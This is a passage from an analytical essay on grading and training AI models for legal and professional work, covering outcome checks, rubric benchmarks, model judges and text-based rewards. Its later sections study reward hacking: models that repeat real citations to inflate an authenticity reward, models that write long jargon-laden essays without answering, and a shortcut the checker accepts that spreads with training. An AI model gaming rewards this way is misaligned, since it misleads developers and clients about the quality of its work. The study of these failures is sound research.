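Other comparisons are more discouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models in two domains and found that they predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistical baselines. The models also exaggerated how much a person's demographic group determines their views. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), synthetic answers can have the right averages but the wrong correlations between questions, which would mislead a company that wants to know whether buyers who care about price also care about safety.

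A forecast that matches a survey perfectly can still be wrong about purchases, because people do not buy everything they say they will. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) describes a better check, which builds simulated households from 39 weeks of real shopping records and compares their purchases with what the real households bought in later weeks. It also compares the simulated purchases with baskets drawn from past purchase rates without a language model, to show whether the model adds anything.

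### What outcomes cannot check

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose a report warns that suppliers are building too many factories and prices will collapse in 2028. The suppliers read it and cancel half the factories, and prices hold. An outcome check marks the forecast as wrong, even though the warning prevented the collapse. Similarly, a prediction that a supplier will fail can come true because customers read it and leave.

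Outcomes also show only how the client's chosen option turned out. If a company follows advice to enter Germany instead of Japan and makes a small profit, nobody learns how it would have done in Japan. A forecaster can give a conditional probability for each option, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

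A correct conditional forecast may still be bad advice. Companies that cut prices may lose market share because they were already in trouble, not because of the cuts. A retailer can isolate the effect of price cuts by making them in randomly chosen shops, but a company deciding whether to enter Japan can't run a similar experiment. FRI's researchers are trying a substitute, the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. It is uncertain whether skill in this setting carries over to real markets.

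The $7.0 billion forecast also resolves years after an investor has to act on it. A developer who used it as a training reward would wait until 2031 for the result. An interim check could test whether the market reaches about $4.5 billion in 2026, but meeting that figure would be weak evidence about the next four years. Testing the model on five-year forecasts from 2020 brings back the leakage problem, unless the model was trained only on text from before that date.

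Court results are an even weaker check on the quality of legal work, since good work can lose and a weak brief can win against a worse one. Each case runs only once, and many disputes settle without a ruling, so those that reach judgment are not a fair sample. Rulings can test forecasts of what judges will do, though not the quality of the briefs. If a lawyer or model gives a motion a 70% chance of success, that forecast can receive a Brier score when the judge rules, and a few hundred such rulings would show whether the forecaster's probabilities are sound.

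## Grading professional judgement with rubrics and model judges

An outcome check can score a lawyer's forecast that a motion will succeed, but it cannot show whether the motion was any good. To judge that, a law firm would ask a senior lawyer to read it. A rubric lists what such a reader would look for as small yes-or-no questions. A model judge answers them one at a time, and a program combines the answers into a score.

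### A rubric for a legal memo

In the invented contract between Harrow Clinics and Pell Software, clause 5 leaves Harrow with nothing to recover if the system fails on 1 February. Suppose this happens and Harrow asks for a memo on what it can claim. A lawyer writes four criteria:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The memo states that Harrow can recover nothing under clause 5 | Essential | 1.0 |
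| It considers whether a court might refuse to enforce the limit | Important | 0.7 |
| It suggests wording for a higher limit | Optional | 0.3 |
| It avoids citing cases that do not exist | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The four kinds and their weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A pitfall is a fault, phrased so that a memo earns the weight by avoiding it. The reward is the weights of the satisfied criteria plus the weights of the avoided faults, divided by the total:

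r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The weights add up to 2.9. A memo that meets every criterion except the second gets 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. A memo that wrongly tells Harrow it can recover its losses, but meets every other criterion, gets 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. A blank page gets 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31, because it cites no invented cases.

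Other rubrics give faults negative weights, so a blank page scores zero. This changes the published scores but doesn't affect training unless negative scores are clipped at zero, because GRPO's scaling within each group cancels the difference.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares such a checklist to the tests that programmers run on their code, and names two errors that a checklist adds. The judge may misread an item, and partial credit can reward incomplete work, as with the memo that scored 0.66 with the wrong answer. But partial credit also helps in training, because a rubric can rank drafts that would all fail a pass-or-fail check.

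As in FrontierCode, a developer can limit partial credit by making the essential criterion a blocker, so that a memo that fails it scores zero. The study of AI-written contract clauses was even stricter, taking each clause's worst score as its result.

### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as a training reward in medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each. GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a separate rubric for every question, working from a reference answer. The researchers then used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model generated 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

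They combined the criteria in two ways. The explicit method uses the formula above. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The implicit method did better overall. Its relative gains over training on a judge's mark without any rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

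GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA has an answer key, so its result doesn't have this problem, but the gain is much smaller.

A second experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps show where the gain comes from:

| Reward in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
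| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by human experts | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points each, and the two together added 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which the judge also gets through the rubric. Weighting the criteria seems to matter less, since rubrics in another comparison scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question, so someone has to write a new rubric, or at least a new reference answer, for every task.

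Neither domain was law or finance, but others have since applied the method there. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a conference on AI in finance, uses experts' rubrics as GRPO rewards. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining rubric rewards with automatically checkable ones did better than using either alone. In the Harrow memo, a citation lookup could check the fourth criterion more reliably than a model judge.

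### A judge with an answer key

A generative verifier is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict on it. Su and colleagues' verifier in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* needs a reference answer but no rubric. It outputs 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reward can be this verdict or, in a "soft" version, the probability the verifier assigns to a 1, so a doubtful match might earn 0.6.

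To make the verifier, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter model grade answers that a smaller model produced during training. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of these grades. The tasks were school mathematics problems and college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, with law and economics among the most common.

In the 2025 version of the paper, a small model answered 15.0% of the college questions correctly before training. Training raised this to 24.2% when the reward came from a fixed rule that looked for the reference answer in the text, and to 31.2% with the verifier's soft reward. In a separate test, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. A fixed rule can therefore provide a worse reward than a verifier when correct answers can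 be worded in many ways.

The verifier receives only the last step of each answer, so an answer with bad reasoning passes if its conclusion is correct. That matters little in an exam with short answers, but a client usually needs the reasoning in a legal memo too, because the other side will attack it.

### Splitting an answer the way lawyers do

Most legal questions have no reference answer. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. The lawyers described splitting it into separate statements, checking whether each is correct and relevant, and then looking for omissions. LeMAJ has a language model do the same. It tags each statement as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, adds any missing ones, and calculates two scores. Correctness is the share of correct statements among those tagged correct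 or incorrect. Relevance combines precision, which irrelevant statements lower, with recall, which omissions lower:

relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, LeMAJ graded an answer to a question about a contract's payment terms. It tagged two statements in the answer as correct, including that invoices are due within 45 days. It tagged as irrelevant the statement that an order form may set different terms, and it added a missing statement about suspending services for late payment. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67. But many lawyers would want to know about an exception to the 45-day rule. If that statement counts as correct, precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and relevance rises to 0.86.

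The researchers compared LeMAJ's scores with lawyers' marks on two sets of answers, one about a legal AI company's own collection of contracts and one from the public benchmark LegalBench. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. "Same mark" is the share of answers on which LeMAJ matched the lawyers on a five-point scale.

| | Company's contracts | LegalBench |
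|---|---|---|
| Correctness, correlation | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, same mark | 95% | 88% |
| Relevance, correlation | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, same mark | 50% | 35% |

LeMAJ gave the same correctness mark as the lawyers for 95% of the answers about the company's contracts, but a judge that gave every answer full marks would have done nearly as well, because more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct. The low correlation of 0.26 suggests that LeMAJ was much weaker at telling the few bad answers from the good ones. The correlation is higher on LegalBench, perhaps because the researchers added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the 150 questions there.

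Most alternatives did worse than LeMAJ. One off-the-shelf judge gave nearly every LegalBench answer top marks for relevance. Its scores matched the lawyers' 45% of the time, more often than LeMAJ's did, but had almost no correlation with them. LeMAJ ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by late 2026 standards, so a current model may well do better.

### Rubric benchmarks in law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a set of 600 finance and 500 legal questions based on what professionals ask AI systems or hear from their clients. A group of 182 professionals wrote the questions and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. The legal contributors had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. One criterion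 with a negative weight penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

When Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* came out in November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now leads the legal leaderboard with 61.6 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 has 52.6. GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4, about the same as o3, a much older OpenAI model. It seems likelier that the rubrics and the judge (the ageing o4-mini) miss some of the improvement than that OpenAI's models have hardly improved at legal advice, given how far those models have advanced elsewhere.

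PRBench also provides the best figures on how well model judges agree with professionals. For 101 tasks, two experts and several model judges decided whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. Scale Labs reports that o4-mini agreed with the experts on 80.2% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 79.6%.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

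κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. With 80% observed and 50% expected, κ is 0.6. Akyürek and colleagues found a κ of 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.589 between the experts themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower at 0.535. On another measure in the same study, the experts were slightly ahead of every judge, so the result for the better judges is best read as a tie. The figures pool law and finance, and they may hide differences between the two.

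Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests longer work. An agent gets an instruction and a client's files and must produce a document, such as a report on a target company's contracts. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the company announced the benchmark on 6 May with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project that used a rubric judge's scores on LAB as a GRPO reward, reports 1,251 tasks and 74,990 criteria, about 60 per task.

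Harvey counts a task as passed only if the document meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on 19 November. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and the model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would pass about 10% of the tasks, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

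All-or-nothing grading suits legal work in one respect, because a single bad clause can ruin a contract. But it is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria, and the errors are independent, a flawless document graded on 60 criteria passes about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Vals AI averages the pass rates of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes the score less dependent on one judge but doesn't remove this effect.

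Rankings also depend on the setup. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' version of the test with a score of 14.2%. In Vals AI's version, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 37th of 44 with 5.0%. The two versions give the agents different tools and use different judges, and Harvey corrected the tasks between the two evaluations. With 120 tasks, a score near 27% also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so Vals AI's top five models are hard to separate.

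### Does agreeing with experts make a judge as good as one?

In PRBench, experts disagree with each other about a fifth of the time, and a model judge agrees with an expert as often as another expert does. These figures suggest, but do not prove, that the judge is as good a validator as an expert.

The argument works if every criterion has a right answer, all mistakes matter equally, and graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose an expert is right with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 79.6% gives a = 88%. A judge that is right with probability b agrees with an expert with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and setting this to 80.2% gives b = 89%. The judge would then be about as accurate as the expert.

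Some mistakes in legal work matter more than others, and an overall agreement rate can hide the serious ones. Suppose a set of 100 criteria includes five decisive ones, such as whether the memo notices that a deadline has passed. Two experts agree on all five and differ on 20 of the others. A model judge gets all five wrong but differs from each expert on only 15 of the others. Every pair agrees 80% of the time, yet no firm would consider the judge as good as the experts. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from medicine. A model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.77 for patients who had not yet received a chest drain, who were in the most danger. A rubric benchmark could guard against this by reporting agreement separately for the highest-weighted criteria.

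Models also don't err independently. If two experts are each wrong 12% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1.4% of the time, so a second reader catches most of the first one's errors. A second model judge that always made the same mistakes as the first would catch none, and real judges fall somewhere in between. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese, Californian and German law, kept a question only if three models from different companies agreed on the answer and its legal source. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question, because agreement between models doesn't guarantee that an answer is legally valid. Artificial Analysis calibrated its judge against a panel of other leading models, a method that cannot reveal a mistake the whole panel makes. Shared mistakes are more serious in training, because a model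 can learn to exploit them.

Even if both problems disappeared, the 80% figure would be evidence only that a model can apply an expert's rubric about as well as an expert can. The experts and judges in PRBench had the criteria in front of them and only had to decide whether an answer met each one. Another expert had already done the harder work of deciding what a good answer needs, so the figure is not evidence that a model could replace that expert.

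Graders score an answer only on the criteria in its rubric. If the Harrow memo also advised the clinic to cancel the contract at once, which might put Harrow itself in breach, it would lose no points under the four criteria above. PRBench asked its contributors to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, and independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But the experts judged only the criteria on the list, so we can infer little from their approval about what was missing. At that acceptance rate, a typical legal rubric of 17 criteria would also include about one that the experts disputed.

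A rubric can repeat a mistake in the question. In an example from Gunjal and colleagues, a science question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word does not exist, and the writer presumably meant "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric includes explaining the effect of "immulcifiers" as an important criterion, and none of its seven criteria rewards an answer for pointing out the error.

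### Two kinds of disagreement

The assumption that every criterion has a right answer does not always hold. Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as missing an exception on page 40, but sometimes both answers are defensible, as with the order-form exception in LeMAJ's payment example. Guha and colleagues point out that lawyers have no universally accepted measure of what makes a contract "good".

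Enguehard and colleagues' results suggest a way to distinguish disagreements caused by oversight from those caused by differing judgement. Two legal experts marked 150 LegalBench answers, first as a whole and then statement by statement. Their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. Marking an answer statement by statement makes it harder to overlook something, so the disagreements that disappeared were probably mostly oversights. Those about relevance remained because the experts had different views of what a client needs to know.

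Some apparent disagreements come from an incomplete question. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval afterwards, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. Two lawyers who gave these answers would both be right, and naming the jurisdiction in the question would resolve the disagreement. PRBench's contributors were encouraged to include such details for this reason.

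A benchmark should treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. When one expert is wrong, the experts can compare reasons, check the source and correct the verdict. Yang and colleagues settled their reviewers' disagreements by checking the official legal texts. When both answers are defensible, a key that accepts only one will wrongly reject the other. This probably happened to a good answer to the finance question about Centene's insurance rebates. A better criterion would accept either conclusion and test whether the answer gives the main reason against the one it chose.

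The distinction also changes what 80% agreement means. If the experts' disagreements are all mistakes, each expert is right about 88% of the time, as calculated above. If they are all defensible differences, both experts are always right, and the agreement rate alone cannot show whether a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time departs from them for good reasons or bad ones.

### Correcting a rubric

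Defenders of rubrics can reply that an expert's overall impression has most of the same weaknesses and is harder to inspect. A rubric is at least explicit, anyone can apply it to another draft, and people can correct it when they find a mistake.

LAB's short history supports this. Between the first two versions of Vals AI's leaderboard, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no document could satisfy and replaced a source file that did not match its task. Those 17 were about 0.2% of all criteria, at about 60 per task across 120 tasks. But an agent passes a task only by meeting every criterion, so they could have made up to 17 tasks (14%) impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the judges could not read tracked changes in Word files, although some criteria depended on exactly which words the agent had inserted or deleted. Vals AI fixed this, and Harvey adopted the fix. If a senior partner had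 marked those documents as poor without itemised reasons, nobody could have traced the problem to invisible edits.

The reply is right, but each advantage has a drawback. A program can apply a bad criterion to thousands of drafts before anyone notices, while a tired reader misgrades only a few. The most successful method in Gunjal and colleagues' study was somewhat less explicit, because the judge itself combined the criteria into one mark. People can correct only the mistakes they find. They eventually notice a criterion that no document can satisfy, because every model fails it. But a missing criterion produces no failures, so a developer is likely to find it only if an expert reads some high-scoring documents without the rubric.

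## When a reward counts the outward signs of legal work

Rewards that a program can calculate from the text are much cheaper than rubrics, and developers have trained several legal models on them. Some of these rewards measure whether the model did the legal work, but others measure features that good legal writing usually has, such as properly formatted citations, which a model can produce without doing the work.

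### The rewards in use

Most of the examples concern Chinese law, where court judgments follow a standard format and so supply large numbers of questions with known answers.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, many of them from China's legal qualification exam. They used GRPO with three rewards. Accuracy is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the output has one marked block of reasoning followed by one marked answer. For legal validity, a second language model reads the reasoning and gives it 0, 1 or 2. It looks at whether the reasoning applies a general rule to the facts, covers every option, and cites laws by their full names and correct article numbers. The total is

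R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × validity

A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, at least 0.9 against at most 0.3. But GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group, so when the model gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, the two smaller rewards decide what it learns from that question. Partial credit for well-formed code has the same effect.

The validity judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the researchers started training from, so it probably shares many of the trained model's gaps in legal knowledge. Still, accuracy rose faster and further with the validity reward than without it.

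Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, used a different reward for each of five tasks:

- reciting a statute, scored by word overlap with the official text;
- listing the statutes that apply to some facts, scored on precision and recall;
- answering questions with 16 options, scored on accuracy;
- predicting a judgment, where a prison term or fine counts as right if it is within 10% of the court's;
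- drafting a legal document, scored with a rubric.

Word overlap is a weak test even when the official text is the answer key, because a model that drops the word "not" loses almost no points.

In *LegalΔ*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reward useful reasoning without a judge. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by σ(0.2 × ΔQ), where ΔQ is how much the written reasoning raises the model's own score for its answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning makes no difference, the factor is 0.5. If ΔQ is 5, it is 0.73. An answer that gets no credit for correctness earns nothing from this term. The factor rises when the reasoning makes the model more confident, which unsound reasoning can also do.

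*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes a style reward that measures only appearance. It compares a text with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five features: legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence length and common phrases. The score doesn't depend on the question, so a judgment about the wrong case could get full marks. Separate rewards for legal content and the chain of reasoning rely mainly on a model judge.

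| Reward | What it measures | How a model can earn it without better legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | The result | Reach the right result by bad reasoning |
| Overlap with a statute's text | Memory of the text | Leave out a short but decisive word |
| Format | Appearance | Put anything in the required sections |
| Similarity to real judgments | Appearance | Copy the style |
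| Share of citations that are authentic | One part of the work | Repeat a real citation |
| A model's view of legal validity | The work, as far as the judge can tell | Write what the judge tends to accept |

The formal checker that Heydari and Leowald propose would add a reward for well-formed legal code.

### Repeating a real citation

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can exploit the reward for authentic citations. This reward looks like one of the safest in the table because it relies on a lookup.

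The program extracts every statute citation from the model's reasoning and, for each one, finds the real provision with the most similar text. It accepts the citation if the name and article number match and the quoted words appear in the official version. The reward is the fraction of citations it accepts, or zero if the reasoning contains no citations.

The researchers started with a model that had already learned to imitate worked examples through supervised training. They then trained it with GRPO, using rewards based on known answers plus the authenticity reward. The authenticity reward stayed on throughout in one version, while the training program could switch it off in the other. The statute-application score measures how well the statutes the model applies match those in the court's decision.

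| | Supervised training only | Authenticity reward always on | Authenticity reward switched off when it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Statute-application score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the model nearly quadrupled its citations, largely by repeating the same statutes. The reward is the fraction of citations that are real, so an answer with two real citations and one false one gets 2/3, or 0.67. If the model repeats one of the real citations nine more times, the reward rises to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the false citation is still there. If r of an answer's n citations are real, repeating a real one k more times changes the reward from r/n to (r + k)/(n + k), which approaches 1 as k grows.

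Repetition probably explains most of the rise in the reward. Before this training, an average answer had about 3.18 × (1 − 0.542) = 1.5 false citations. If 1.5 of the 12.46 citations after training had been false, the reward would have been about 0.88. The actual reward was 0.934, which corresponds to about 0.8 false citations per answer, so the model may also have invented fewer statutes. This estimate is rough because averaging each answer's ratio generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

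Counting each statute once would return the example to 0.67, but a model could still raise its score by citing real statutes that have nothing to do with the case, because the lookup does not test relevance.

### Switching a reward off

Hu and colleagues' remedy leaves the reward's formula alone and limits how long it applies. They divide rewards into primary ones, which match the final goals and always stay on, and six auxiliary ones. The auxiliary rewards cover two kinds of output format, the format of citations, writing style, authenticity, and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. Only one is active at a time:

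1. After every 100 training steps, the program tests the model on a separate set of cases with known answers.
2. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, the program retires the active auxiliary reward.
3. It restores the model to its best-scoring version from the period when that reward was active.
4. It activates the next auxiliary reward. After the sixth, training continues with the primary rewards alone.

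On the full benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, this method had an average score of 0.779. Keeping all six auxiliary rewards on gave 0.767, no better than supervised training alone, and using only the primary rewards gave 0.768. The advantage of about 0.01 is small, and some of it could be chance, because results varied by 0.006 when the researchers changed the order of the six rewards in another experiment.

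The method also takes more compute, because restoring an earlier version means repeating the lost steps. Training can take 1.8 times as much compute as standard GRPO, not counting the extra tests.

The program checks only whether the score on known answers has stopped rising, not whether the model is reward hacking, so a trick that develops while the score is still improving will survive. The model in the experiment still repeated itself slightly more than before. A developer training a model to write briefs would also need another measure of a good brief to decide when to retire a reward, and if that measure is itself a proxy, the same problem arises.

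### An essay with no answer

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the primary rewards kept paying for correct answers, and the statute-application score did not fall. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed that protection. They trained Qwen3-8B, the same base model, with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

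r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right. The table gives results on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
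| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

A response without a formatted answer counts as wrong, so accuracy is the share of responses with a formatted answer (second row) times the share of those answers that are correct (third row). It fell from 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training to 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after, and the missing answers account for the whole fall. It is unclear whether the model became better or worse at law, because the 65.7% comes from about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%, and on a smaller test the trained model got one of its five answers right.

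The correct answer to one question about a consumer contract was yes. Before training, the model's entire response was "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words about what happens to a contract when one of its clauses is invalid, and never answered the question. This longer response had no citations and no jargon from the researchers' list, so only its length raised its reward.

Length had the smallest weight in the reward but changed the most relative to its normal variation. The untrained model rarely cited anything, so GRPO had few responses with citations to reinforce, but every group had longer responses it could reinforce. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, especially length, as the most common target of reward hacking.

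Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect this kind of empty, lawyerly writing. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

### Is it optimal not to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk give a short proof that a model trained on such a reward does best by never answering:

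1. The reward depends only on the citations, jargon and words in a response.
2. Assume that the model can write an equally long and dense text with or without an answer line.
3. Leaving out the line then costs nothing, so a model that never answers scores at least as well as any model whose responses have the same features on average.
4. It scores strictly better than a model that sometimes gives a bare "Answer: Yes", because short responses earn less.

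The proof is sound, but it does not explain why the answer line disappeared. The advantage in step 4 comes from writing more, not from withholding an answer. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a long essay and then answers also earns the maximum reward. Training did not protect the answer line because answering does not change the reward.

The likely cause is a length limit, which Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge. They cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in both training and testing. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and 250 in its second half. Since the prompt asked for the answer at the end, many responses may have been cut off before reaching it.

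The model may therefore have learned to avoid answering, or merely to write until the limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish the two, which Sahoo and Shenk leave to future work. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that a reward for length can ruin a model's output, but weak evidence that models learn to be evasive.

### Would the proposed fixes work?

Sahoo and Shenk first propose adding a reward for correctness, which is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, multiplied by a weight. With any positive weight, adding a correct answer to an essay raises its total reward. They calculate that the weight must exceed about 2 for a correct answer alone to compete with an essay that gives no answer, because the answer alone scores about −1.1 on the original reward and the trained model's responses average about 1.0.

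Even a weight of 2 adds little reward for answering when the model is unsure. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains on average 2 × (0.556 − 0.444) = 0.22 by answering, about as much as it would gain from 50 extra words. If it is right less than half the time, it scores higher by not answering. That might suit a legal assistant that should admit uncertainty, but a developer should choose it deliberately. This fix also works only when the correct answers are known.

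The second proposal, a penalty of at least 0.5 for giving no answer, doesn't need them. A model can avoid the penalty by ending every essay with "Answer: Yes", so the penalty would restore the format without rewarding correct answers. Sahoo and Shenk also recommend capping the reward for length below the token limit and asking for the answer first. The cap is sensible and easy to add. Putting the answer first keeps it from being cut off, but the model then has to answer before it has written any reasoning.

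Their third proposal is to reward only citations that a case database confirms. This would improve on checking the form of case names, since every name the trained model cited passed that check, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. But Hu and colleagues' model exploited a reward that already used a lookup. Rewarding the number of confirmed citations would be even easier to exploit, because repeating a real case would raise the total until it reached the cap.

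### What known answers add

Training on legal questions with known answers improves models. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.779. Supervised training produced 0.126 of this gain (91%), and reinforcement learning added the remaining 0.012. Reinforcement learning alone added 0.033, so the model learns some of the same things from both methods.

The supervised stage depended on known answers too. The questions and answers for 2.7 million examples came from court documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. The researchers kept a piece of reasoning only if the model they were about to train could use it to reach the court's answer within a few attempts.

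The reasoning seems to have improved along with the answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's reasoning to DeepSeek-R1's for helpfulness in 70% of comparisons, up from 18% for the untrained model. The judge also supplied two of the auxiliary rewards, which could have inflated the result. But it matched the majority view of three legally trained annotators 84% of the time, so much of the gain is probably real.

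Other projects got more from reinforcement learning:

| Project and test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, five legal tasks | 63.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Li and colleagues, qualification exam | – | 56.4 | 62.4 |
| Cai, Zhao and colleagues, three benchmarks | 46.6 | 48.0 | 50.4 |

Dai and colleagues' model reached 70.5 without the confidence factor, so ordinary rewards for correct answers produced about half the gain from reinforcement learning.

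Cai, Dai and colleagues got a less favourable result on the same five kinds of task. Rewards for matching known answers raised the average score only from 60.6 to 60.9, while a reward model trained on their rubric scores raised it to 66.7. They argue that a reward for the answer ignores the reasoning behind it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the five tasks are themselves scored on answers. Their training set for these tasks was also less than half the size of Dai and colleagues', which may have made a difference.

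The court's decision is an imperfect answer key even for these tasks. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the court gave a man who sold petrol without a licence a suspended sentence of eight months in prison and a fine. The trained model predicted six months, which would score zero under a 10% tolerance, although many lawyers would call it a good estimate. The model also correctly cited Article 52 of the Criminal Law, which governs fines, but the reference answer did not include that article, so a program that compared the two lists of statutes would have marked the citation as a mistake.

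## How a checker's errors grow when a model is trained against it

A checker that makes few mistakes on ordinary drafts can make many on drafts from a model trained against it. Training leads the model to produce more of whatever the checker accepts, including the bad work it accepts by mistake.

An invented example shows how quickly a checker's errors can grow during training. A model writes legal memos in two ways. In 99% of drafts, it works through the problem and gets it right 30% of the time, and the checker judges all of these drafts correctly. In the other 1%, it takes a shortcut and calls some case "directly on point" without reading it. These drafts are always wrong, but the checker always accepts them. At the start of training, the checker wrongly accepts only 1.4% of bad drafts.

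Suppose each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The shortcut always passes and honest work passes 30% of the time, so the odds of the shortcut over honest work grow by a factor of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 per round.

| Rounds of training | Drafts with the shortcut | Drafts that pass | Drafts that are good | Bad drafts wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
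| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 86% | 6% | 86% |

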